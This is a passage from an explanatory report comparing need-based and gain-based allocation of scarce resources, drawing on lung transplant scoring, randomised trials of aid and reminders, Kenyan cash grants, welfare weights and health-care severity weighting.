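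*Waitlist Deaths Dropped Under New Lung Transplant Allocation System* (2025), an American Thoracic Society press release on research presented at a conference that year, covers a longer period. It reports that 11.2% of patients died or left the list before 2017, compared with 8.4% after OPTN widened the area for sharing lungs that year and 4.1% under the new score. Among the most urgent 5% of patients, the risk of dying on the list was three times as high before 2017 as after 2023. A steep urgency curve should reduce these deaths, but medicine and the supply of organs also changed over those years, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the score.

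The simulations predicted that patients with blood type O would receive transplants considerably faster, but their transplant rate fell, according to Neeraj Sinha's comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution but wrote in a personal capacity, explains that the old rules gave priority to patients with exactly the donor's blood type, and that the modelling underestimated the effect of removing that priority. OPTN raised the points for type O in September 2023, and the rate improved.

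### Does rewarding urgency delay referral?

Sinha also argues that the score encourages doctors to send patients for transplant too late. Lung doctors see that moderately ill patients gain nothing from being on the list, so they start to refer people later. Patients then become frail and malnourished while they wait, and they gain less from surgery than they would have earlier. Hospitals also earn money from procedures meant to keep very sick patients alive until a transplant, even if no transplant follows. Sinha suspects that this may shorten patients' lives overall, but concedes that it is hard to prove.

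The score gives patients an incentive to delay a transplant until they are sicker. Suppose a patient would live 333 of the next 365 days without a transplant, which is about the median, and her condition worsens until she would live only 100. Her urgency points rise from 0.3 to 9.7. The delay lowers her total score only if it also shortens her expected life after surgery by more than 687 days, nearly two of the five years counted. The worry is that patients will actually become worse off, whereas in homelessness services people worry that applicants will exaggerate how badly off they are.

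*High Composite Allocation Score Predicts Worse Early Outcomes Following Lung Transplantation* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,795 recipients. Of the 18% with scores of 40 or more, 90.5% were alive one year after surgery, compared with 94.8% of the rest. More than a third of the high-scoring group had needed a machine to oxygenate their blood outside the body before the transplant, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the others.

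This confirms that very sick patients have worse results, but it doesn't show that they gain less from a transplant, because most of them probably had much less time left without one. The study also doesn't compare similar patients whose doctors referred them early and late. To test Sinha's idea, researchers would need to know how ill patients were when a doctor first considered a transplant, but the registry follows people only once they are on the list. The stable nine-month survival is mild evidence against a large, immediate harm. But American rules have favoured urgency since 2005, so any habit of late referral could be much older than the new score.

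Sinha proposes lowering a patient's priority past the point where further illness reduces the benefit of a transplant. That would make the score more like battlefield triage. It would require a reliable estimate of that point, and it would deny lungs to some people who would die without them.

### More points for being nearby

The local organisations that recover organs are supposed to offer lungs to patients in order of score, but in 2024 they placed about 15% of lungs out of sequence. In October 2025 OPTN's Board asked the lung committee to address this. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, thought the new score had made the ranking too cumbersome to follow. The first 25 patients on a typical list now came from about 15 hospitals, up from 8 (OPTN, 2025). If each offer takes half an hour to answer, reaching the twentieth patient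 can take more than 11 hours.

Committee members doubted this explanation because most of the skipping happened near the top of the list, before coordinators had contacted many hospitals. An HRSA representative suggested that coordinators might see a long list of hospitals and go straight to one likely to accept. Both explanations are plausible but suggest different remedies. A handful of organisations did most of the skipping, which is a reason to investigate them before changing everyone's score.

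On 17 November, 12 committee members recommended no change while they watched the trend, which was already improving. When asked which option they would choose if the Board insisted on a change, nine picked a 15% weight for efficiency with a new distance curve and three abstained (OPTN, 2025). Simulations suggested that this option would shorten the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and slightly increase deaths on the waiting list, though the increase was within the margin of error. Three days later, the Board adopted the option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025).

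The Board took the 5 extra points proportionally from the rest of the score. Urgency, survival and patient access each fell from 25 to 23.61, and biology from 15 to 14.17. Because these all shrank by the same percentage, patients at the same distance from a donor kept the same order. The policy's formulas show that the new distance curve had a much bigger effect than the new weight.

| Distance from the donor (nautical miles) | Efficiency points before | Efficiency points after |
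|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.83 | 14.70 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.75 |
| 700 | 7.90 | 8.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.18 | 3.75 |

A patient 1,000 miles away used to score 1.25 points less than an otherwise identical patient at 400 miles, and now scores 9 points less. Raising the weight to 15% without changing the curve would have widened the gap to less than 2 points.

Suppose the nearer patient has median urgency and the two are otherwise alike. Before the change, the distant patient came first if he would live fewer than about 260 days of the next year without a transplant. Now he comes first only if he would live fewer than about 99. In the simulations for the original score, 37% of lungs travelled at least 500 nautical miles, usually to reach a high-priority patient. The new curve therefore penalises many of the journeys that took lungs to urgent patients.

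### Objections and the position in late 2026

The change took effect on 7 May 2026, and OPTN invited public comments only afterwards. The ISHLT (2026), the main international society for heart and lung transplantation, strongly opposed it. It pointed out that out-of-sequence lung placements had already returned to their earlier level by the time the Board voted, and that nobody had shown that the weights caused them. It also objected that OPTN had not completed the modelling the committee asked for. Sinha added that a measure that can wait almost six months to take effect is not an emergency.

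Two directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital were concerned about older patients with scarred lungs. These patients can deteriorate quickly but lose points for their shorter expected survival, and the directors feared that the new rule would also cut them off from distant donors. The Lung Transplant Foundation counted nearly 350 comments sent through its website before the deadline, but it supplied a template letter, so the number is better evidence of how worried patients were than of independent judgements about the policy.

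Sinha suggested that if efficiency had to make up 15% of the score, the extra points should come only from the 20 given to children, who would still have an unbeatable advantage with 15. That overstates the advantage, since an adult as ill as Sol gets 17 points for urgency alone. Sinha's proposal would still have protected the points for urgency and blood type, though it would have somewhat reduced the sickest children's lead over the sickest adults.

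HRSA's concern deserves more weight than many of the comments gave it. Points for urgency do not help a patient if a coordinator skips her, and the recent improvement might not have lasted once people stopped watching. But that supports enforcing the ranking at least as much as changing it. A committee member had asked whether being skipped raised a patient's risk of death more than the proposed change would, and nobody had the data to answer.

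The emergency rule expires twelve months after taking effect unless the Board adopts or replaces it. According to OPTN (2026), a Board member was still asking in June 2026 for out-of-sequence figures by organ to judge the lung change, and HRSA staff were still building the system to provide them. The comment period closed on 3 July. By late November, OPTN had announced two other policies that the Board approved on 6 November, but no final decision on lungs.

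## Why need is easier to predict than gain

The liver and lung scores use two predictions for each patient, survival with a transplant and survival without one, but only one of these outcomes can be observed. Likewise, an agency can see how a family fares with a flat or without one, but not both. It can check its predictions of how people fare without help by following those who get none, but it can never check how much help changed a particular person's life. This makes gain much harder to estimate than need, which is a large part of why agencies rank people by risk.

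### One outcome per person

Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the help and Y(0) for the outcome without it, and call the two *potential outcomes*. If X stands for everything an agency has on record about someone, such as age, income and past hospital stays, the quantities to predict are

need: E[Y(0) | X]

gain: E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

where E[… | X] means the average among people with the same records. The second quantity is the *conditional average treatment effect*. Because it is an average, two people with identical records get the same predicted gain, even if the help would transform one life and do nothing for the other.

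*Risk-based targeting* ranks people by how likely they are to have a bad outcome without help, and *gain-based targeting* ranks them by how much the help would improve their outcome. To predict risk, an agency needs only records of people who went without the help, and it usually has plenty from the years before a programme began. One risk model can also serve several purposes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that American courts use the same predictions of whether a defendant will miss a court date to decide on both detention and supervised release. A prediction of gain applies to only one kind of help, so the court would need a new estimate if supervised release changed from counselling to electronic tagging.

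### How confounding reverses a ranking

Suppose 200 single adults and 200 families come to a housing agency. Half of each group are in a crisis that the agency's database does not record. Without help, those in crisis have a 30% chance of still being housed a year later, and the others have a 70% chance. Help raises that chance by 10 percentage points for any single adult and 20 for any family.

The agency can help 100 of each. Caseworkers give 80 of the single adults' places to people who are not in crisis, because they seem readier to use the help. Among families they do the opposite and give 80 places to those in crisis, because children are at risk. A year later the database shows this:

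| | Still housed, helped | Still housed, not helped | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 72% | 38% | 34 points | 10 points |
| Families | 58% | 62% | −4 points | 20 points |

Anyone who relied on the database would conclude that the help greatly benefits single adults and slightly harms families. Next year's places would then go to single adults, who actually gain half as much as families. This is *confounding*, which occurs when something affects both who gets help and how they would have done without it. Recording more facts about each person solves the problem only if the crisis is one of those facts. The St. Louis homelessness records have the same weakness.

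A *randomised trial* avoids confounding by choosing at random who gets help. If the agency had chosen its 100 single adults and 100 families this way, about half of each group would have been in crisis, both among those it helped and among those it didn't. On average, 60% of the helped single adults would have stayed housed, compared with 50% of the others. For families, the figures would have been 70% and 50%. The trial would therefore have shown the true average gains of 10 percentage points for single adults and 20 for families.

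Predictions of need can go wrong in the same way. The true baseline in this example is 50% for both groups, but among people who got no help, the observed rate is 38% for single adults and 62% for families. Records from before the programme would have given the correct figure. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, developers more often train a model on all past cases, whatever help each person received. People whom an earlier programme rescued then appear never to have been in danger, and a model trained before a successful reform keeps overestimating risk afterwards.

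### The noise that remains

Drawing lots removes the bias, but an estimate of gain is still noisier than an estimate of risk. If 1,000 people, half of whom will have a bad outcome, are divided into two equal groups and nobody gets help, the estimated difference in risk between the groups has a standard error of about 3 points, so it will typically be off by roughly that much. If a trial instead gives help to a random half of each group, the estimated difference in *gain* between the groups has a standard error of about 6 points, because it compares four averages of only 250 people each.

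Twice the error matters because groups usually differ much less in gain than in risk. A 30-point difference in risk is common, while a 5-point difference in gain could be important and hard to find. To detect that difference in gain as reliably as the difference in risk, researchers would need 144 times as many people, and few social programmes have ever run a trial of that size.

### Five trials

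In the broadest test of the two kinds of targeting, *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2025) reanalysed five randomised trials. For each trial, they trained a model of baseline risk on the untreated group and a model of gain on both groups, then compared the average gain among the people each model would have chosen.

| Help | People analysed | Outcome | Gain-based compared with risk-based |
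|---|---|---|---|
| Large one-off grants to very poor households in India | 796 | household spending | no clear difference |
| Job training in the United States | 722 | income in 1978 | somewhat better, but could be chance |
| Liquorice gargle before surgery | 236 | sore throat four hours afterwards | no clear difference |
| Acupuncture for chronic headaches | 401 | headache severity a year later | no clear difference |
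| Kindergarten classes of 13–17 instead of 22–25 in Tennessee | 3,712 | test scores | clearly better |

In most of the trials, people at higher risk tended to gain more, as agencies that rank by risk hope. For job training, estimated gain did not rise with risk. The estimates in every trial were so noisy that very little of the evidence for a link was statistically significant, and people at the same level of risk differed a great deal in estimated gain. Targeting by risk generally did a little better than choosing at random, though never by a clear margin.

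Gain-based targeting did clearly better in only one trial, which was by far the largest. A few hundred people and a short list of facts about each provide little data for predicting gain, so the three results of "no clear difference" do not show that everyone gained equally.

Sharma and Wilder therefore ran a second test in which gains were easier to predict. They let the gain-based rule use each person's actual result in the trial, which no agency could know in advance. Gain-based targeting then clearly beat risk-based targeting in all five trials. It also did at least as well as risk-based targeting when they introduced confounding by deleting up to 40% of the treated people who seemed to have gained most and of the untreated people who seemed to have least to gain. They conclude that agencies should invest in richer data and accept some risk of bias to get it.

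This second test is much weaker evidence than it looks, because each person's result affects both the ranking and the measure of how well the ranking did. Suppose a programme does nothing and everyone has a 50% chance of success. The method would assign a gain of 100 points to each treated person who succeeded and each untreated person who failed, and a loss of 100 points to everyone else. Choosing the top half would then make this useless programme appear to have an enormous benefit. The real trials are less extreme, but some of the advantage they show must come from chance. The test therefore gives a generous upper limit on what better prediction could achieve, and it is little help in estimating how much confounding a real agency could tolerate.

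### How much extra weight would risk need?

A policymaker might prefer risk-based targeting even if it produces a smaller total gain, because a gain to someone at high risk seems more valuable. Sharma and Wilder calculated how strong that preference would have to be. They multiplied each person's gain by a weight proportional to

e^(αr)

where r is the person's rank by risk, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A person at the 75th percentile of risk then counts e^(α/2) times as much as a person at the 25th. If α is 0 everyone counts equally, and if α is 3 the ratio is about 4.5 to 1.

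They report that in almost every case where gain-based targeting worked at all, risk-based targeting overtook it only when α was at least 3, and typically higher. So 4.5 to 1 is closer to a minimum than to an average. With real predictions and 5% of the data deleted, the ratio was about 6 to 1 for acupuncture and 12 to 1 for small classes. Across both tests, 8 of the 39 positive values of α in their tables are below 3, nearly all of them where at least 30% of the data had been deleted.

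With real predictions, though, risk-based targeting needed no extra weight to do at least as well for the Indian households and the surgery patients. The pattern for job training is mostly noise. With 20% of the data deleted, no ratio up to 100 to 1 was enough to favour risk. With 25% or 30% deleted, no extra weight was needed, and with 35% deleted, no ratio up to 100 to 1 was enough again.

The weights also depend only on rank. A person at the 75th percentile gets the same extra weight whether she is far worse off than the person at the 25th or only slightly so, whereas a prioritarian would want to know how far apart they are. The same question of how much weight the poorest should get arises in a study of cash transfers in Kenya. Sharma and Wilder accept that their comparison may not persuade officials who think the most vulnerable should come first whatever the results.

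### Reminders for student aid

College students in the United States must reapply for federal financial aid every year, and many miss the deadline. In 2017 the City University of New York and the non-profit ideas42 sent reminders by text and email to a random half of 25,167 community-college students. The reminders raised the share who reapplied on time from 37% to 43%.

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, asked which students the college should have chosen if it could have reminded only half of them. Ranking by risk would mean starting with the students least likely to file. To rank by gain, they used a *causal forest*, which averages the results of thousands of decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits students into groups by the facts on record, with splits chosen to make the reminder's effect differ as much as possible between groups.

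| Who gets the reminders | Renewed on time | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | none |
| The half least likely to file | about 38.5% | less than a third |
| A random half | about 40% | half |
| The half with the largest gains predicted by the causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half chosen by a simpler model (below) | just under 42% | about 75% |

Risk-based targeting did considerably worse than choosing students at random. The students least likely to file were also hard to persuade, and some of them had already left college. A text message was often enough to prompt students who were close to filing anyway.

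The causal forest had 25,000 students to learn from, but Athey and colleagues got their best results by predicting each student's chance of filing *without* a reminder and assuming that the reminder multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor. Under that assumption, a reminder that raises a 50% chance to 56% raises a 5% chance only to about 6%, and a 95% chance only to about 96%. The model therefore puts students with middling chances first and the least likely filers last.

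This approach suits agencies that already have a good risk score. They can keep the score and run a trial to find out how gain varies with risk, which takes far less data than estimating gain from dozens of facts. Gain will not always peak at medium risk, and nobody at the university could have known that it did there without the trial. Text reminders are also a very weak form of help, and cheap enough to send to everyone. An hour with an adviser might have most helped the students who did not respond to the texts.

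### Large claims from health care

Doctors usually give stronger treatment to patients at higher risk. In *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach*, Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) compared this approach with treating everyone whose predicted gain was above zero. They used two trials that randomly assigned 10,672 people to a target of below 120 or below 140 for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings. The lower target prevented strokes, heart attacks and similar events in 1.65% of people whose pressure was at least 130, and in 9.36% of people with a positive predicted gain.

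The second number is hard to believe. Those people made up 80% of the participants, and across both trials 9.3% of people with the ordinary target had an event, against 7.7% with the lower one, an overall gain of 1.6 points. If four-fifths of the participants gained 9.36 points on average, the remaining fifth must have lost about 30 points on average, which would mean the lower target caused a stroke, heart attack or similar event in nearly a third of them. The researchers took steps to keep each person's own result out of that person's prediction, but chance has probably still inflated the figure.

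The smaller gain, 1.65 points, is almost exactly what treating everybody achieved, so choosing people by their blood pressure did no better than choosing them at random. Both trials recruited people already at high risk, which leaves less room for blood pressure to make a difference than in the general population.

How closely need and gain match can also depend on which outcome is measured. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes two analyses of an experiment in Oregon that gave low-income adults Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Blood pressure improved most among people who had previously spent little or nothing on health care. Depression fell most among older people who already had many health problems. An official who wanted to extend the insurance to those who would gain most would first have to choose between the two outcomes.

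The newest evidence comes from clinics in Washington State, where Medicaid patients at highest risk of needing hospital care can get help by phone or in person from community health workers, pharmacists and therapists. In September 2024, one group of clinics began ranking these patients by how much the help was likely to reduce their hospital and emergency visits, while another group kept ranking them by risk. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) followed 9,266 patients and estimated that the new ranking cut these visits by 92 per 1,000 patients a month, from an expected 188.

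The top thirds of the two rankings had only about a fifth of their patients in common, no more than two unrelated lists would be likely to share. The new ranking favoured patients with recent diagnoses, refused prescriptions or a sudden loss of food or income, while the old one favoured patients with several long-standing illnesses.

Halving visits merely by changing the order of a list would be remarkable, even if a pharmacist can plausibly do more about a refused prescription than about advanced heart failure. Staff reached only 31% of the patients. The estimated reduction among those patients was 208 visits per 1,000, which accounts for about 64 of the overall reduction of 92 per 1,000. The rest would have to come from people who never received the service. Managers chose which clinics would switch, rather than assigning them at random, so something else may have changed at those clinics.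 All but one of the researchers also work for Waymark, the company that provides the service and could profit from the algorithm. Both groups of clinics considered only the 30% of patients at highest risk, so the study supports ranking by gain among people in great need but does not test replacing need with gain.

### When the records mismeasure need

A model can predict its target accurately and still rank people badly if the target is a poor measure of need. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra care to their sickest patients, and many choose the patients with software that predicts how much each person's health care will cost. Sicker people tend to cost more, but cost also depends on whether a person can get to a doctor and on what the doctor does.

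In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the software predicted costs and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Suppose that two women have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees her specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work for appointments and costs $5,000. Software that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first woman higher, although the second is probably in more danger.

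Checking the software's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the software predicts cost well. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that hospitals had a practical reason for choosing cost. They collect data mainly for billing, so cost is the outcome they have on record for everybody.

Targeting by gain is open to the same kind of error. If a hospital measures success by money saved, the woman who seldom sees a doctor would appear to gain nothing, because she has little spending to cut and good care would probably raise her costs at first. A ranking by gain therefore has the same difficulty in measuring how well off people are, and it also requires estimating an outcome that never happened.

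### Trials that still favour people in need

Agencies rarely run randomised trials because someone in desperate need may miss out on a place while someone in less need gets one. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, propose a compromise that gives everyone some chance of a place and people at higher risk a better chance. This resembles the weighted lottery that Broome's account of fairness suggests, but its purpose is to find out whether a programme works.

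A person whose chance of a place is p adds noise to the estimate of the average gain roughly in proportion to

1/p + 1/(1 − p)

The expression equals 4 at a chance of 50%, about 11 at 90%, and about 101 at 99%. If an agency always serves everyone above a cut-off and nobody below it, the expression is infinite, because there is no one similar to compare them with. Giving the neediest people a 90% chance instead of a 99% chance therefore lowers their chance of help only slightly and makes the evidence far better. Wilder and Welle use an algorithm to find the chances that minimize noise while still directing a required share of the help to people at high risk. In practice, it moves some places from people just above the cut-off to people just below it.

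They tested the method on two sets of records from Allegheny County, where Welle works for the human services department. For 9,213 people who had been eligible for housing help, risk was the chance of four or more emergency visits in a year. For 76,052 people released from jail, it was the chance of going back within a year. The best designs reached 90% as many people heading for a bad outcome as strict risk-based targeting would, and needed roughly 1.5 to 3 times as many participants as an ordinary trial. The cut-off comparison that economists use to study exam schools would have needed 4 to 10 times as many.

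Wilder and Welle used real records but assumed the effects of the help. Their main analysis assumed that it cut everyone's risk by a tenth, and other patterns gave broadly similar results. They also set out to measure a programme's average gain, which takes far fewer people than learning who gains most. A county that ran such a trial would learn whether its housing programme works before it could tell which applicants the programme helps most. Wilder and Welle think that learning whether a programme works may matter more, since replacing one that does nothing could help people more than improving the order in which they receive it.

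## How much priority for the worst off justifies serving them first

Even an agency that could predict everyone's gain perfectly would have to decide how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone worse off. Prioritarians hold that it counts for more, but their principle doesn't specify how much more. Economists express this as a *welfare weight*, the value of a unit of gain to one person relative to a unit of gain to another. Once the agency chooses a weight, it can calculate whether to serve the worst off first.

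### The weight that changes the choice

Suppose A would have an income of yA without help and would gain ΔA from it, while B would have yB and gain ΔB. A planner who values income according to a curve W should serve A first when

W(yA + ΔA) − W(yA) > W(yB + ΔB) − W(yB)

Say that A has 100 and would gain 20, and that B has 200 and would gain 50. Three common curves give these values:

| W(y) | Value of A's gain | Value of B's gain | Who comes first |
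|---|---|---|---|
| y (money counts equally) | 20 | 50 | B |
| ln y | 0.182 | 0.223 | B |
| −1/y | 0.00167 | 0.00100 | A |

(Each row has its own scale, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

B gains 2.5 times as much as A, so A comes first only if each unit of A's gain counts for more than 2.5 units of B's. If money counts equally for both, each unit of A's gain counts for 1 unit of B's. Under the logarithm, equal percentage gains are equally good, so it counts for about 2, because A has half of B's income. Under the third curve, it counts for about 4. In all three cases, the value of a person's next unit of income is proportional to 1/y^ρ, where y is their income and ρ is 0, 1 and 2 respectively. A comes first when ρ is above about 1.3.

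### Cash grants in Kenya

In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025; working paper 2022), Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues applied this kind of test to a large randomised trial in western Kenya. GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded, offered every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages $1,000, about three-quarters of what a household spent in a year.

The researchers analysed 4,749 eligible households, in villages with and without the grants, and surveyed them at randomly varied times up to 31 months after the grants were due to begin. They used 16 facts recorded beforehand, such as household size and livestock, to predict how much each household would consume per person without a grant and how much a grant would raise its total consumption. They then picked out the half with the lowest predicted consumption (the most deprived) and the half with the largest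 predicted gains (the most affected). They used the trial's results, not the predictions, to measure how much each half gained.

Without grants, people in the deprived half consumed about $500 a year, compared with $910 in the affected half, a difference of 45% after adjusting for local prices. But a grant raised a household's yearly consumption by $405 in the affected half and $247 in the deprived half, so the gain was 64% larger in the affected half. Only 26% of the affected half also belonged to the deprived half, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two groupings were unrelated.

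Household size was the strongest predictor of both need and gain. Affected households had about six members on average, while deprived ones had about three and were more often the homes of widows. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that a large household can spare someone to try a risky but profitable venture. Dividing the gains by household size reverses the order, with roughly $67 per person in the affected half and $83 in the deprived half. A planner who counts every member still has a reason to prefer the large household, because one grant there helps six people instead of three.

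The same point explains the study's one exception. On an index of food security, based on questions such as how often people skipped meals, the deprived half gained about as much as the affected half. But the index works like a per-person measure, so an equal improvement reaches twice as many people in a household of six as in a household of three. In total food consumption, the affected half again gained nearly twice as much as the deprived half.

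The difference in gains is much less certain than the difference in need. With other reasonable prediction methods, the gap in consumption gains fell from $158 to $132 or $89, and the confidence intervals for both lower estimates included zero. For assets the gap was $34, with an interval from $123 in favour of the affected half to $58 in favour of the deprived half. When the researchers used ordinary regression, which tends to fit chance variation as if it were a real difference, the half classed as most affected gained $351 and the half classed as most deprived gained $335. They take this as a reason to use better methods. It also suggests that an agency with less data or expertise could easily give up priority for the poor without achieving larger gains.

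### How redistributive a planner would have to be

Haushofer and colleagues then asked which half of the households a planner would choose if free to weigh both need and gain. Their main curve was

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α

where a larger α gives more priority to the poor. A dollar then counts e^(100α) times as much for someone who is $100 poorer. One way to choose α is to ask how cautious people are with their own money, on the reasoning that someone behind a veil of ignorance would treat the risk of being poor like any other risk. The second column below gives the sure sum that a person with each α would accept in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing. The third applies the same α to the $410 gap in average consumption between the two halves.

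| α | Sure sum accepted | Weight on a dollar to the average deprived person, relative to the average affected person | Chosen households in the deprived half | Chosen households in the affected half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | $49 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | $49 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | $41 | about 20 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | $33 | about 450 | 96% | 29% |

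Volunteers in a Nairobi laboratory had an average α of about 0.001. A planner with that α splits the grants fairly evenly, with slightly more going to the affected half. Someone who would take $41 instead of the gamble seems only a little more cautious, yet a planner with the same α as that person values a dollar to the average deprived person about 20 times as highly. The gamble is therefore a poor guide to how redistributive these preferences are.

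The published paper concludes that targeting solely by deprivation is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". The less deprived half gains 1.64 times as much on average, so if every household gained the average for its half, any weight above about 1.6 on the deprived half's gains would make it the better one to serve. Serving only the deprived half requires a far larger weight, because some households just above the line would gain a great deal. With the family of curves in the earlier example, the share of chosen households that come from the deprived half is 43% under the logarithm, 53% under −1/y, and 64% when ρ is 4.

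In the 2022 version, a planner with an α of 0.015 still gave 64% of the grants to households outside the deprived half, but the published figure is 4%. The lower figure is more believable, because a planner who gives hundreds of times as much weight to a dollar for a poor person has little reason to give it to anyone else.

When Haushofer and colleagues simulated a second round of grants with α at 0.001, most households in the deprived half that had received nothing in the first round were passed over again. They made up 23% of all households, and the planner chose only about one in nine of them in the second round. A rule that looks balanced in a single round could therefore leave out the same widows repeatedly. The researchers warn that targeting by gain may deepen existing inequalities, and that marginalised people might need larger or longer support before they could make full use of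 it.

The researchers also caution that the results cover one kind of aid over about two years, in an area where most households own land and inequality is limited. The grants also had large effects on neighbours, raising local economic activity by about $2.50 for each dollar given. The researchers found no sign that they could predict who would benefit most from other people's grants, but they could not test whether some recipients do more for their neighbours than others.

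### Niger, Malawi and China

The Kenyan trade-off is not universal. Haushofer and colleagues cite Premand and Schnitzer's study of a cash programme in Niger, which compared a poverty formula with other ways of choosing recipients and found no evidence of a conflict between need and gain. In Malawi, Basurto and colleagues found that village chiefs tended to give farm supplies to households that would get higher returns from them than the households a strict poverty formula would have picked. Chiefs may have information that a formula lacks about who has the land and labour to use fertiliser well.

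Researchers can also infer what priorities would explain a programme's past choices. In *Who Is Prioritized?*, Liu, Ling and Lin (2026) did this for Dibao, China's minimum-income benefit, using a method developed by Björkegren and colleagues. They studied 3,102 households that did not receive Dibao in 2017, 265 of which did by 2019. They fitted a score that multiplies a household's characteristics by its predicted gains in food and education spending. The score lost 34% of its power to explain who got the benefit when they prevented it from favouring low incomes, but only 4% when they removed the predicted gains.

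The design made it likely that officials would appear to have a strong preference for need. Applicants have to be below a local income limit, so officials could not have ignored income. The predicted gains were calculated from the same seven characteristics already in the score, so they could add little to its fit. Officials may have known things about a family's prospects that a national survey did not record.

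### The price of fairness

Computer scientists often describe the cost of favouring the worst off as the *price of fairness*. Breugem and Van Wassenhove (2022), in *The Price of Imposing Vertical Equity Through Asymmetric Outcome Constraints*, trace the idea to work published in 2011 and 2012 and define it as the share of the largest possible total that a fair allocation gives up:

price of fairness = (largest total − total under the fair rule) / largest total

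The percentage of welfare lost by giving the good to Ana instead of Ben depends heavily on what the total includes. If it includes all the welfare of Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee, choosing Ana lowers it from 175 to 150, a loss of 14%. If it includes only the gain from the good, it falls from 35 to 10, a loss of 71%. If it includes all the welfare of the four people and of 100 bystanders with 50 points each, the loss is less than 0.5%. An advocate of either rule could therefore choose the total that best supports their case.

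The formula also assumes that the unweighted total is what matters. If value is measured on the −1/y curve instead, serving B ahead of A gives up 40% of the available value.

Nguyen, Das and Garnett (2021), in *Scarce Societal Resource Allocation and the Price of (Local) Fairness*, calculated the maximum possible price under two rules. They describe the first, leximin, as helping the "neediest first". The second applies leximin after rescaling each person's costs, and is meant to favour the people who benefit most from the resources. They then measured the price on artificial data and on data about how well different homelessness services work. The benefit-based rule typically had a much lower price than leximin, and the measured prices were well below the theoretical maximum.

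A rule that favours large benefits should lose less total benefit, so the direction of the result is expected. The finding that worst cases are a poor guide to how much total benefit a fair rule loses in practice is more useful for an agency. The benefit-based rule can still lose a lot in some situations.

### Needs met or outcomes achieved

Extra resources can also change how much efficiency an agency appears to give up for fairness, depending partly on what the agency measures. *Effect of Resources on the Efficiency-Fairness Tradeoff for Allocation Problems* (Singh, Kanich and Kash, 2026) illustrates this with street sweepers. If a city counts needs met, every extra sweeper in a region adds as much as the last, so the efficient plan concentrates them in the neediest region and more sweepers tend to widen the gap. If it counts the time between cleanings, a second sweeper halves the wait,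 but a third cuts the remaining wait by only a third. The efficient plan then spreads sweepers out, and adding more tends to make the result fairer.

Even a city that measures waiting time can reach opposite conclusions about whether inequality has fallen, depending on whether it compares differences or ratios. In one of their examples, a large grant cuts the wait from two days to six hours in region A and from one day to three hours in region B. The gap shrinks from 24 hours to 3, but region A still waits twice as long. If the city had instead counted clean days per month, it would have found near equality before the grant, with 28 in region A and 29 in region B.

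Suppose region A has four times as much street as region B, and each region's wait is its length of street divided by its number of sweepers. The plan with the shortest combined wait gives region A twice as many sweepers as region B.

| Sweepers | Waits under the efficient plan | Waits if both regions must wait equally | Extra combined waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 and 24 hours | 40 hours each | 8 hours (11%) |
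| 24 | 6 and 3 hours | 5 hours each | 1 hour (11%) |

With eight times as many sweepers, every wait is one-eighth as long, so ratios and percentages stay the same. A city that watches only the percentage would conclude that equality adds as much waiting as before, when it now adds one hour. Singh and colleagues argue that combining costs with ratios in this way often leads to unreasonable conclusions, though they accept that absolute gaps are harder to interpret. A housing agency has a similar choice between counting the vulnerable people it houses and counting how long they keep their homes.

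Whether an allocation is fair also depends on how fairness is measured. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) shows that the same allocation can favour one group when judged by improvement and another when judged by regret, which is how far people fall short of the best they could have had. If one group gains 8 points out of a possible 10 and another gains 20 out of a possible 40, the second group has improved more, but its regret is 20 points, compared with 2 for the first.

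### Severity weights in health care

Some health systems set an explicit weight for the worst off when they decide which treatments to fund. They start with the healthy years that patients with a disease will lose under existing care. *Absolute shortfall* is the number of quality-adjusted life-years patients lose, and *proportional shortfall* is that number divided by the quality-adjusted life-years they would have had left without the disease.

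The two measures can rank patients in opposite orders. Vera is 25 and would have 50 more good years without her disease, but it will leave her with 35. Walt is 80 and would have six more without his, but it will leave him with six months. Vera loses 15 years, or 30% of the good years she would have had, while Walt loses 5.5 years, or 92%.

Norway uses absolute shortfall, so it counts Vera's disease as the more severe. In 2015, a Norwegian expert group proposed giving the most severe conditions up to three times the usual weight. The Netherlands has used proportional shortfall, with ceilings of €20,000, €50,000 and €80,000 for each quality-adjusted life-year, so it would pay up to four times as much to give Walt an extra year as to give one to Vera. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) introduced a system in 2022 that uses whichever of the two measures gives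 the higher weight. The possible weights are 1, 1.2 and 1.7.

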